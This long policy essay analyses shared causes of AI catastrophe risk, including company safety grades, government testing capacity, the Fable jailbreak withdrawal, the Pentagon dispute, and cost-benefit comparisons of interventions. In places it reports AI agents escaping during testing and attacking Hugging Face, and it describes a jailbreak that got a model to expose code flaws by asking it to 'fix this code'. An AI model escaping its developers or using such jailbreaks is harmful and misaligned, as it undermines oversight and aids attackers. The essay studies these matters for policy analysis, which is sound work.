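Every step in a loss of control may take place inside one company. Misuse involves AI companies, DNA suppliers, police forces and hospitals, and attackers can look for the weakest. A single well-run company can therefore do more to keep control of its own models than to stop a determined group from finding help elsewhere.

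Correction is also more useful against misuse, because attackers often give defenders a second chance. Suppose people get each of the first four steps right 90% of the time, so that all four go right in 66% of cases. If they catch 90% of their failures early enough to try all four steps once more, they succeed in 86% of cases. Aum Shinrikyo failed several times with biological weapons, and killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto nine months before the Tokyo attack. The police missed the chance to stop the group because they suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. If an AI system escaped for good, there might be no second chance, and the success rate would stay at 66%.

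### What separates competent operators

The sociologist Barry Turner argued in *Man-made Disasters* (1978) that warning signs usually build up for years before a large accident while people explain them away. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, hot gas had damaged the seals in its booster rockets on several flights. Each shuttle returned safely, so engineers and managers came to accept the damage. Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch, called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. NASA lost a second shuttle in 2003 after growing used to foam breaking off the fuel tank.

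Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and where trouble spreads faster than people can react. Thousands of AI agents sharing the same tools seem to fit this description well.

Some organisations nevertheless do dangerous work with few accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised what such organisations have in common. Their staff treat small failures as clues to large ones, distrust simple explanations, watch the work as it actually happens and practise recovering from surprises. In an emergency, the person who knows most makes the decision, whatever their rank. Weick tells of a sailor who reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where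 a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until somebody found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor.

It is unclear how much these habits explain. The researchers chose only organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether those with bad records had the same habits. Scott Sagan found many near-accidents in the apparently excellent safety record of American nuclear weapons, including some caused by the safety measures themselves. A carrier crew also repeats the same task thousands of times with familiar equipment, whereas an AI company replaces its most dangerous product every few months.

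### How AI developers compare

The best-known attempt to grade AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety. Seven experts used 37 indicators to assess nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the highest scores, out of 4, as 2.66 (C+) for Anthropic, 2.28 (C) for OpenAI and 2.01 (C) for Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In existential safety, the weakest category, no company got above C−. The previous December, Fortune (2025) had reported only Ds and Fs in that category.

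The reviewers found weaknesses at every step:

- xAI had no data on whether its models could do AI research.
- Several companies had no measurable thresholds for deciding that a model was dangerous.
- OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's own Safety Advisory Group, and at Google DeepMind it was unclear who besides the executives could halt a release.
- xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release.
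- Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which makes it harder for staff to speak openly about mistakes.

OpenAI's arrangement resembles the shuttle contractor's, where managers could also overrule the specialists. The reviewers also complained of a "moving goalpost", because four companies had weakened their promises to pause as their models came closer to the limits. Vaughan described people accepting a risk because it had become familiar, but the companies gave other reasons for weakening their promises, including competition.

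The grades rely on published documents and a survey of the companies, so they partly measure how much a company writes down. OpenAI came first in risk assessment, but in July its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. A single incident does not prove the grade wrong. Incident reports are also hard to compare, because a company that reports no escapes may be unable to detect them.

OpenAI's response to its escapes was mixed. After the first escape, it stopped some training and published what had happened, much as the carrier's officers responded to the lost tool. But it searched thoroughly for unknown gaps only after a second escape. An outside review in October 2026 also found gaps in one developer's internal monitoring.

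### Measuring what a government can do

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. Researchers usually estimate it from signs such as the share of national income collected in tax, the quality of the census, and expert opinions of the civil service. Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman combined 21 such indicators into a single score in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021).

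A score for a whole state is a poor measure of whether its officials can test an AI model, so it is better to look at the agencies that do the testing. The staff and budget figures below date from 2024 and 2025. The American figures may have changed since 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government vetting of the most powerful models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

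| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A few dozen | More than 125, many of them not working on model safety |
| Budget | About £66 million a year | Up to $10 million a year | About €46.5 million to set it up |
| Legal power over developers | None | None of its own | Can demand information, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
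| Access to models | By agreement, often before release | By agreement, often before release | Can demand access |

Britain has the strongest testing team but depends on companies cooperating voluntarily. The EU AI Office has the strongest powers, but it has been able to use them only since August 2026, and most of the companies it would use them on are American. CAISI, the American body, is in the same country as the leading developers but has the smallest budget of the three.

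Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the Future of Life Institute's grades, although the European Union has some of the strictest AI laws. The reviewers collected their evidence before the AI Office could impose fines, so its grade is only weak evidence that the law doesn't work. But it suggests that publishing rules was not enough to make a company competent.

### Aviation-style testing

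Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside testers would have to examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If they found unacceptable risks in a model, the government could block or reverse its release. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

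One testing system would therefore address both loss of control and misuse. Amodei wants to limit the blocking power to the four dangers and to protect it against political favouritism. The testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described his ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

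Suppose eight developers each release four models a year that need testing, and each model must be checked for four dangers. That makes 128 assessments. If each takes five specialists six weeks, the work adds up to 3,840 person-weeks, or about 85 people working 45 weeks a year. That is most of the British institute's technical staff, and it doesn't include the people needed to inspect companies' security, investigate incidents or defend decisions in court.

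Testers also need spare time. If models arrive at random and one team takes six weeks on average to test each, the simplest queueing formula gives an average wait of

6 × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) weeks

where ρ is the share of the time the team is busy. A team that is busy half the time makes developers wait six weeks, and one that is busy 80% of the time makes them wait 24. At 95% the wait is over two years. Several teams sharing one queue would do better, but the pattern is the same.

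One of David Sacks's central objections was about queues. He predicted that the proposal would create long waits and handicap the United States against China, and called it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that restaurants and carmakers thrive under safety rules, and that China already regulates the labelling of AI-generated content more strictly. Restaurants don't replace their whole menu with something untested every few months, so Kahn's comparison doesn't quite answer the objection about queues, but a well-staffed agency would.

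Funding alone cannot give such an agency everything it needs, because the science of testing AI models is young. Aircraft inspectors can rely on a century of engineering, but Anthropic has said that its own tests often failed to establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

The FAA's history also shows the danger of relying on a company to certify its own products. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of them. FAA engineers did not fully understand a new flight-control program that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

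Private testing can work if the companies being tested do not choose and pay the testers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In part of the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

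### One general quality or many local ones

Weak institutions are a strong shared cause of AI catastrophe risks only if competence is fairly general. If competence is mostly specific to each task, a government could become much better at testing AI models without getting any better at tracing terrorists or talking to a rival in a crisis.

The American response to COVID-19 included a serious failure and a great success in the same year. In February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent laboratories a test with a faulty component, and took about three weeks to fix it. Other laboratories could have used their own tests, but the Food and Drug Administration required them to get emergency authorisation and did not relax the rule until 29 February. By then South Korea, which had found its first case at about the same time as the United States, had tested tens of thousands of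 people.

In May the government began Operation Warp Speed, which backed several vaccines at once and paid for factories before the trials had finished. Regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year but reached only about three million. By April, however, they were giving more than three million doses a day.

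The vaccine programme had one clear goal, billions of dollars, and the skills of drug companies and the army to draw on. It could also succeed even if any single vaccine failed. Testing for the disease, by contrast, depended on one laboratory's design, while the rules held back alternatives. A government that is bad at supervising AI companies might therefore still be good at paying for defences, such as vaccines or secure software.

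Studies disagree on whether countries rated as better prepared for an epidemic fared better against COVID-19. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the best-prepared country. A study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (2022) found that preparedness scores had no meaningful association with rates of infection or death from COVID-19, but that countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) then adjusted for age and for uncounted deaths, and found that better-prepared countries did have lower mortality, with the United States as an exception. Some of these researchers worked for an organisation that helps to produce the index.

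Natural disasters provide better evidence that competence is a general quality. The economist Matthew Kahn found in 2005 that richer countries and those with better institutions had fewer deaths from disasters, even though disasters struck them about as often. But this pattern mostly separates rich, well-governed countries from poor, badly governed ones. The few governments that oversee frontier AI developers all have considerable resources, so a general competence score may not help much to predict which of them would handle an AI crisis well.

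Agencies within one state can also differ greatly. Katherine Bersch and colleagues (2017) compared about a hundred federal agencies in Brazil and found that some were highly professional while others were full of political appointees. Competence therefore seems to be partly general and partly local. Public trust, the ability to hire specialists quickly and clear rules about who is in charge would help in almost any crisis, while knowing how to test a model for deception would help mainly with loss of control.

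### The withdrawal of Fable

In June 2026 the American government forced a leading AI model offline worldwide within hours, though its reasons were much less impressive than its power. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury Secretary about it on 11 June.

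The next day the government barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use either model, in the United States or abroad. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials accuse the company of dismissing their concerns. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. Anthropic says it never refused to fix anything and that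 the government had approved the release.

Whether Anthropic could have met the demand depends on what the demand was. The security expert Katie Moussouris reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Fable refused to review a program for security flaws but produced repairs when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". A model has to find a flaw to repair it, and an attacker could use what it finds. Moussouris concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model less useful to defenders.

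Yet by the end of the month Anthropic had largely blocked the technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that stops it in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic could therefore meet a demand to block this technique, though probably not in 90 minutes, but it could not have met a demand to make Fable immune to jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that probably no company could do so at present, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

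There was also no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, based on four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique was easy to use, but Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the one demonstration attack in the report. Officials told FOX Business that the technique had opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, disputed this in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), saying only the Mythos models could carry out whole attacks on their own.

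Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. If that is right, the government was much better at carrying out its decision than at making it. It learned of the problem from a company, acted within about a day, and took 18 days to lift the controls. Axios' sources called the controls a blunt instrument that officials used in haste while struggling to keep up with the technology.

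Mistakenly withdrawing a model can also do a lot of damage, because people who defend computer systems lose the same tools as attackers. Britain's government has since begun examining how losing access to American models would affect the country. Under Amodei's testing regime, the government could still withdraw a model, but only after a technical assessment. The law would also need a faster procedure for emergencies, perhaps one that let officials impose a short ban while testers checked the evidence.

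### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A few months earlier, Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

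On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. He also mentioned the opposite option of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

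The California court temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, and in August it ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three measures. They based it largely on a claim that Anthropic could secretly access its models inside military systems, which they later backed away from. The judge also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic right after calling it a danger.

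A second court disagreed about a parallel designation under a different law. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that Hegseth had acted within his authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the judges had stressed that AI models are unpredictable and that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

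The Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, and one can reasonably argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armies use technology. But the government went beyond choosing a supplier when it tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

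### Whether a more capable state is more dangerous

These two cases support the main objection to building state capacity, which is that it could also help a government seize power. Officials who can withdraw a model for safety reasons can also threaten to withdraw it from a company that criticises them. In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished infrastructural power, the ability to carry out decisions throughout a society, from despotic power, the ability to make them without anyone's consent. Rich democracies usually have a lot of the first and little of the second. Mann's distinction suggests that a government can become more capable without becoming more despotic, but a ruler who escapes the limits on despotic power also gains the state's infrastructural power.

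AI could make that escape easier. Amodei points out that an army of automated drones might obey an unlawful order that soldiers may refuse. An AI system could also infer what each citizen believes from personal data that the government may already buy legally. He would ban the use of autonomous weapons inside the country, let courts or a legal panel switch such weapons off, and stop the government from buying data for mass surveillance. He also wants people facing government action to have AI at least as good as the government's.

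Supporters of greater state capacity reply that courts can restrain its misuse. In the Pentagon case, a court blocked the government's measures after about a month, but another court later upheld a similar measure. A month may be fast enough to protect a company's contracts, but it would be far too slow to stop a seizure of power that took a few days, unless judges could order an immediate halt and the people or machines carrying out the plan obeyed.

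Dividing the power between several bodies works faster because it can stop an order before anyone acts on it. Suppose an order needs approval from an agency, a court and a committee of the legislature, and each would wrongly approve an abusive order one time in five. If their mistakes were independent, all three would approve it less than 1% of the time. But if each would refuse one justified order in ten, together they would block 27% of the justified ones. The protection is weaker if one leader appoints the members of all three, since their mistakes then have a common cause and are no longer independent. A law could reduce delay by letting one agency impose a two-week ban and requiring the others to approve any extension.

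Outside auditors can reveal abuse that courts and legislators would otherwise never hear about. But the auditors in the White House accord of September 2026 check companies, not the government's own use of AI. American agencies have inspectors general for that purpose, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. Auditors who are supposed to restrain a president need funding and protection from dismissal that the president does not control.

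Companies are a weaker check than the Pentagon dispute might suggest. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contracts, and it could not enforce them technically or see how the military was using Claude. Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military uses.

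The danger also depends on which capacities a government builds. Specialists who can recognise a deceptive model add very little to the government's power over citizens, whereas the power to switch off any company's model adds a lot. Even testing has some risk, because officials who examine models before release see the most powerful hacking tools before the public has any defence against them. Keeping the testers separate from the military and intelligence services would limit this risk, but it would also make some of the worst dangers harder to test for, since much of what governments know about biological weapons and cyberattacks is secret and held by those services.

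## When to work on shared causes and when on single routes

Spending on state capacity, or on any other intervention, may increase one risk while reducing others. Anyone deciding how to spend the next billion dollars, or the next ten years of a career, has to weigh how much of the total risk each option removes against how much risk it adds and how much money or time it takes.

### What the next billion dollars buys

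For a lever on a shared cause, the calculation is:

Risk removed per unit of effort = (effect of the cause on total risk) × (change in the cause per unit of effort) − (risk added elsewhere per unit of effort)

In the example of five strongly linked routes, closing one route removes 5.0 points of total risk, as much as lowering q, the probability of the bad state, by 8.7 points. If closing one route costs $10 billion (an invented figure), a lever has to lower q by more than 0.87 points per billion dollars to reduce total risk more for the same money.

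| What $10 billion achieves | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|
| Closes one route | Removes 5.0 points |
| Lowers q by 5 points | Removes 2.9 points |
| Lowers q by 10 points | Removes 5.8 points |
| Lowers q by 10 points, but makes a seizure of power 2 points likelier in both states | Removes 4.3 points |
| Lowers q by 10 points, but makes a seizure of power 10 points likelier in both states | Adds 1.4 points |

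Closing a route becomes the better choice once the side effect reaches about one point, and above eight points the lever does more harm than good. A more powerful lever can have a larger side effect and still be the better choice. If the same money halved q, the lever would beat closing a route until it raised the chance of a seizure of power by almost 12 points.

Political efforts often succeed or fail as a whole, but the same calculation works because total risk rises linearly with q. A campaign with a 35% chance of halving q reduces expected risk as much as closing one route for certain. If the chance is 10%, it reduces expected risk by only 1.4 points.

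Real cost estimates are rare. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says the first hardware for verifying an agreement between the United States and China would cost less than $10 billion. His team puts the chance of an agreement like the one they propose at 5–20%. If the hardware cost $5 billion, and closing a route cost the invented price, the hardware would be worth buying only if it raised the chance of an agreement that halves q by at least about 17 percentage points. If no agreement were possible without the hardware, it would be worth buying at a 20% chance of agreement but not at 5%.

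### Unlisted routes

Acting on a shared cause also reduces the risk from routes nobody has thought of, provided they depend on the same cause. Suppose the example has a sixth, unknown route as strongly linked as the others. Halving q then removes 15.6 points of risk instead of 14.4. Closing one of the known routes removes 4.2 points instead of 5.0, because the unknown route may still lead to catastrophe. Lowering q by only 6.7 points is then enough to match closing a known route.

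This advantage disappears if the unknown route is unrelated to the cause. Its constant 11% chance would then reduce the value of both options by the same proportion, so their ranking would not change. Some surprises would probably be like this, such as a physical or biological discovery that is dangerous even when handled carefully.

### When closed mechanisms are replaced

Public health researchers have studied a related problem for thirty years. In *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, Link and Phelan (1995) asked why poorer people die younger even though the diseases that kill them have changed. Low social and economic status was associated with higher death rates in all 14 major categories of cause of death. Earlier researchers had explained such gaps by particular mechanisms, such as diet or dirty water. Link and Phelan argued that status gives people flexible resources,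 including money, knowledge and social connections, which protect them from whatever is dangerous at the time. When doctors learn to prevent a disease, the people with the most resources benefit first, so the gap returns in another form. Link and Phelan called status a fundamental cause because the mechanisms linking it to early death are, as they later put it, "reliably replaced" (Phelan and Link, 2015).

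Racing between AI developers may work the same way. If a law requires tests before release, a hurried company can use its untested models internally. If the law covers internal use too, the company can pass the tests by a smaller margin or spend less on security. Each rule closes one way of saving time, but the company still wants to save time. If half the danger from a closed route returned through other routes like this, closing it would remove only 2.5 points, and a lever would match that by lowering q by about 4.4 points.

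If the theory is right, resources should matter most for deaths that people know how to prevent, and very little for other deaths. In a European comparison described in *Educational inequalities in mortality amenable to healthcare*, Mackenbach and colleagues did find the smallest educational gaps in deaths that nobody could prevent. But the pattern is weaker for medical treatment. In Poland, according to *Socioeconomic inequalities in mortality from conditions amenable to medical interventions*, less educated people were 1.88 times as likely as others to die of treatable conditions and 1.85 times as likely to die of other conditions. In parts of southern Europe, the gap was larger for conditions that medicine could not treat.

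Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy (2024), in *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks*, tested the theory on 2,421 German monks born between 1840 and 1959, who differed in status but had similar food, housing and medical care. The padres had university degrees and usually led the monastery, while the brothers worked as cooks, gardeners or gatekeepers. In the general population, status differences typically go with a gap of five to ten years in life expectancy, but the researchers found no significant difference between padres and brothers in any generation.

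This fits the theory, since status matters little where it brings no advantage. It also fits a simpler explanation, which is that the monasteries removed most of the known mechanisms at once by equalising diet, housing, work and care. The study can't show whether removing them one at a time would have failed. Men who enter a monastery may also differ from other men to begin with.

Another difficulty, noted by Schmitz and colleagues, is that gaps in mortality are not always larger in countries with more economic inequality, although the theory suggests they should be. Freese and Lutfey, in *Fundamental Causality*, ask what keeps producing new mechanisms. People's deliberate use of resources is one possible source, but so are habits and the way hospitals treat different patients. The same question applies to AI. A company under pressure will look for a new shortcut when it loses an old one,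 and a terrorist who cannot get a pathogen may try a cyberattack. But nobody looks for a substitute when a hotline prevents an accidental war. New dangers are therefore most likely to replace old ones where somebody gains from the dangerous behaviour.

A larger difference between the two subjects is that the theory explains why a gap between rich and poor persists, while AI policy is about the total amount of danger. Vaccines and clean water left a gap in mortality, but they greatly lengthened the lives of poor people, so closing mechanisms one by one was very successful at reducing total harm. *Social conditions as fundamental causes of health inequalities* (Phelan, Link and Tehranifar, 2010) itself recommends continued medical progress together with measures that make its benefits depend less on wealth. One example would be adding fluoride to tap water, which protects people's teeth whether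 or not they can afford a dentist. Similarly, a safeguard built into the chips or software that every AI developer uses would not depend on each company choosing to pay for it.

### Broad and targeted efforts

People who want to improve the distant future have argued about a similar choice. *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (Beckstead, 2013) contrasts work on specific challenges humanity will face with work on its general ability to deal with challenges. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* gives Beckstead's best-known argument for the general kind. Suppose someone in 1500 read about a telephone in a novel and wanted people in the future to communicate well over long distances. Designing telephones would have been useless, because the reader knew nothing about electricity. Becoming a teacher, or defending science against religious and political threats,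 would have helped more.

Toby Ord replied that earlier centuries are a poor guide because most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. People can now work directly on the actual danger, which nobody in 1500 could do. He also pointed out that broad efforts such as education already receive tens of thousands of times more money than targeted ones. If each doubling of spending achieves the same improvement, an extra dollar does ten thousand times less where spending is already ten thousand times higher, so broad work would have to be ten thousand times as important to be equally worthwhile.

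Both arguments apply only partly to the shared causes of AI risk. Restraining a race between a few AI companies is much more specific than promoting education or world peace, and far fewer people work on it. The EA Forum's entry distinguishes the number of paths by which an action could help from the number of steps on each path, which the word "broad" tends to conflate. A speed limit on AI research acts on several routes in a few steps. Better schools might also act on several routes, but only after pupils have grown up, voted and taken jobs in government, when the most dangerous period may be over. Ord's objection is strongest against work that needs many steps to have an effect.

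### Reasons to doubt that the causes will move

The shared causes of AI risk are political, and other people are already trying to influence them, often in the opposite direction. AI companies can spend far more on lobbying than safety groups can, and a president may reject a slowdown no matter how much anyone spends to persuade him.

A small donor's share is also tiny. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes several grants in *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI*. One gave $100,000 to the Brookings Institution for talks between American and Chinese security experts about military AI. Another gave €115,000 for talks on the use of AI to make biological weapons. At the invented price of $10 billion for closing a route, the $100,000 grant would pay for itself if it had about a 1 in 290,000 chance of leading to an agreement that halved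 q.

Nobody can tell a one in 290,000 chance of doing good from a one in 29 million chance, or from a small chance of doing harm, so it means little that the first seems easy to believe. Founders Pledge considers whether the talks could speed up the race by drawing attention to a rival's progress. It replies that a country uncertain about its rival tends to prepare for the worst. That is reasonable, although models of races give conflicting results on whether knowing a rival's progress makes developers more careful. An engineer can measure whether an air filter removes viruses, but the organiser of a dialogue can't observe how much less likely a war has become, only how many people took part.

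Soares doubts the hope some people have that a frightening accident will change the shared causes when argument cannot. He thinks a shock moves the world into a new and stranger state, with no tendency towards the one reformers wanted. After the 2012 American election, he thought he saw public pressure building that might force both parties to become more reasonable. The pressure did produce a change in 2016, but not in the direction he had expected, and he was disappointed.

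Elections are only loosely comparable, and there are counterexamples, such as the test ban that followed the Cuban missile crisis. The attack on Hugging Face influenced the leaders of AI companies but not the American government.

A frightened government might also choose a different remedy. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes the United States and China agreeing to delay superintelligence until 2040. One reader objected that most politicians do not connect AI safety with China, and that an American government facing public anger would be more likely to take over the AI companies. A takeover might end the race between the companies, but it would also put all their models under one president's control. Anyone who plans to use a crisis therefore needs a specific proposal ready, and some reason to think that governments will prefer it to simpler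 and more dramatic ones.

### Defences close to the harm

Another strategy is to strengthen whatever would stop an attack or accident from becoming a catastrophe, without acting on the causes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies and governments are slow to adopt new tools even when those tools improve quickly.

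They also think developers can't prevent misuse by training a model to refuse. For instance, a model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether its user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. The programs that filter email and block fraudulent websites have much more information, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defences there.

More broadly, they recommend building resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. This includes incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They chose these measures partly because experts disagree deeply about the future of AI. Better software security, for example, is useful whether AI turns out to be an ordinary or an extraordinary technology. They argue that restricting powerful models to a few companies would make society more fragile, since a single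 failure could then affect everyone.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed something similar in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to develop technologies that favour defence over attack faster, especially those that don't give a central authority more power. He sorts them into physical protection against weapons, protection against disease, computer security, and tools that help people judge information.

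Many of these defences work against several routes. A terrorist and an escaped AI system have different aims, but both might use a pathogen or break into a power grid, and the same defence could stop either. The entries in the table are judgements.

| Defence | Routes it could help against | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More secure software | Misuse, loss of control, war | Protects a dictator's systems too |
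| Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light and faster vaccines | Misuse, and loss of control if an AI system spreads a disease | Few |
| Public fact-checking tools and prediction markets | Seizure of power, gradual loss of influence | Whoever runs them could mislead people |
| Defences against missiles and drones | War | A protected state may be more willing to strike first |
| Staff who can take over from AI systems | Gradual loss of influence, loss of control | Costs more than full automation |

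In the five-route example, a defence that makes three of the routes a quarter less likely removes 4.0 points of risk, nearly as much as closing one route completely. It doesn't change q, and it often needs no treaty or new law. For example, a hospital can install air filters while the race continues. Such defences usually add little risk elsewhere, but missile defence is the main exception. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972 partly because each feared what the other might do if it were protected.

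Resilience is weakest against loss of control to a very capable AI system. Defenders need to protect everything, while a system that can find flaws faster than people can repair them may need only one flaw. Slow adoption also offers little protection, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them. Recovery, the other half of resilience, depends on people still being in a position to carry it out. Kokotajlo thinks society could manage most misuse by terrorists and criminals, except for biological weapons, where attackers may have a lasting advantage.

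In January 2025, Buterin suggested supplementing defence by giving governments the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need weekly permission from several international bodies to keep running. Lack of time is a shared cause of the risks, and he meant the measure to give people longer to prepare their defences.

### Why the two kinds of work need each other

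Soares noticed that technical researchers often assume policy experts will deal with the politics, while policy experts assume researchers will solve the technical problem. If either group fails, the other's work may achieve very little. A slowdown without useful research may only postpone a catastrophe, and a safe design doesn't protect anyone if rushed companies refuse to use it.

*AI 2040* describes in unusual detail how to use the time gained from an agreement. In its scenario, developers stop in the mid-2030s at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and have AI from other companies watch them. Enormous numbers of these systems then do alignment research until people can build something safer. Kokotajlo thinks even ten years would probably not be enough for human researchers alone.

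Such an agreement would not last for ever. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that arms control treaties tend to collapse within a few decades, and that better chips and methods would gradually make secret projects easier. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using them would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Alignment research that takes eight years would therefore finish before the agreement ended, but research that takes thirty years probably would not.

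The scenario also shows how design can reduce the risk that a lever adds elsewhere. Publishing how companies train their models would make it harder for a few people to build secret loyalties into them. Allowing companies in several countries to catch up would prevent any one of them from dominating the rest. The United States and China would each put new data centres where the other could disable them, for example in third countries. This would discourage cheating and prevent either side from using the extra computing power to race if the agreement failed. Each feature also makes the agreement harder to negotiate, so the same effort changes the cause less.

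Technical work can in turn make agreements easier. In the earlier game between two developers, a penalty of 2 deterred cheating only if inspectors caught at least half of it. If a cheaper safety technique halved the gain from cheating, catching a quarter would be enough. According to Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's roadmap for AI companies, summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a leading company that finds a cheap way to align AI can give the method to its competitors and expect them to use it. If the method is expensive, competitors in a hard race will probably ignore it, and somebody will have to restrain them by other means.

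Dung and Mai suggest two ways around a high safety tax. Publicly funded projects could develop the high-tax techniques, since they don't have to keep up with commercial rivals. Researchers could also try combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition they examined that clearly makes both fail. Nobody yet knows whether this would work in a leading model. If it does, work on a single route would also make racing less dangerous.

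### Greenblatt's plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tried to quantify how much political will matters. He described four levels of political will and estimated how likely each was to occur and how likely misaligned AI would then be to take over.
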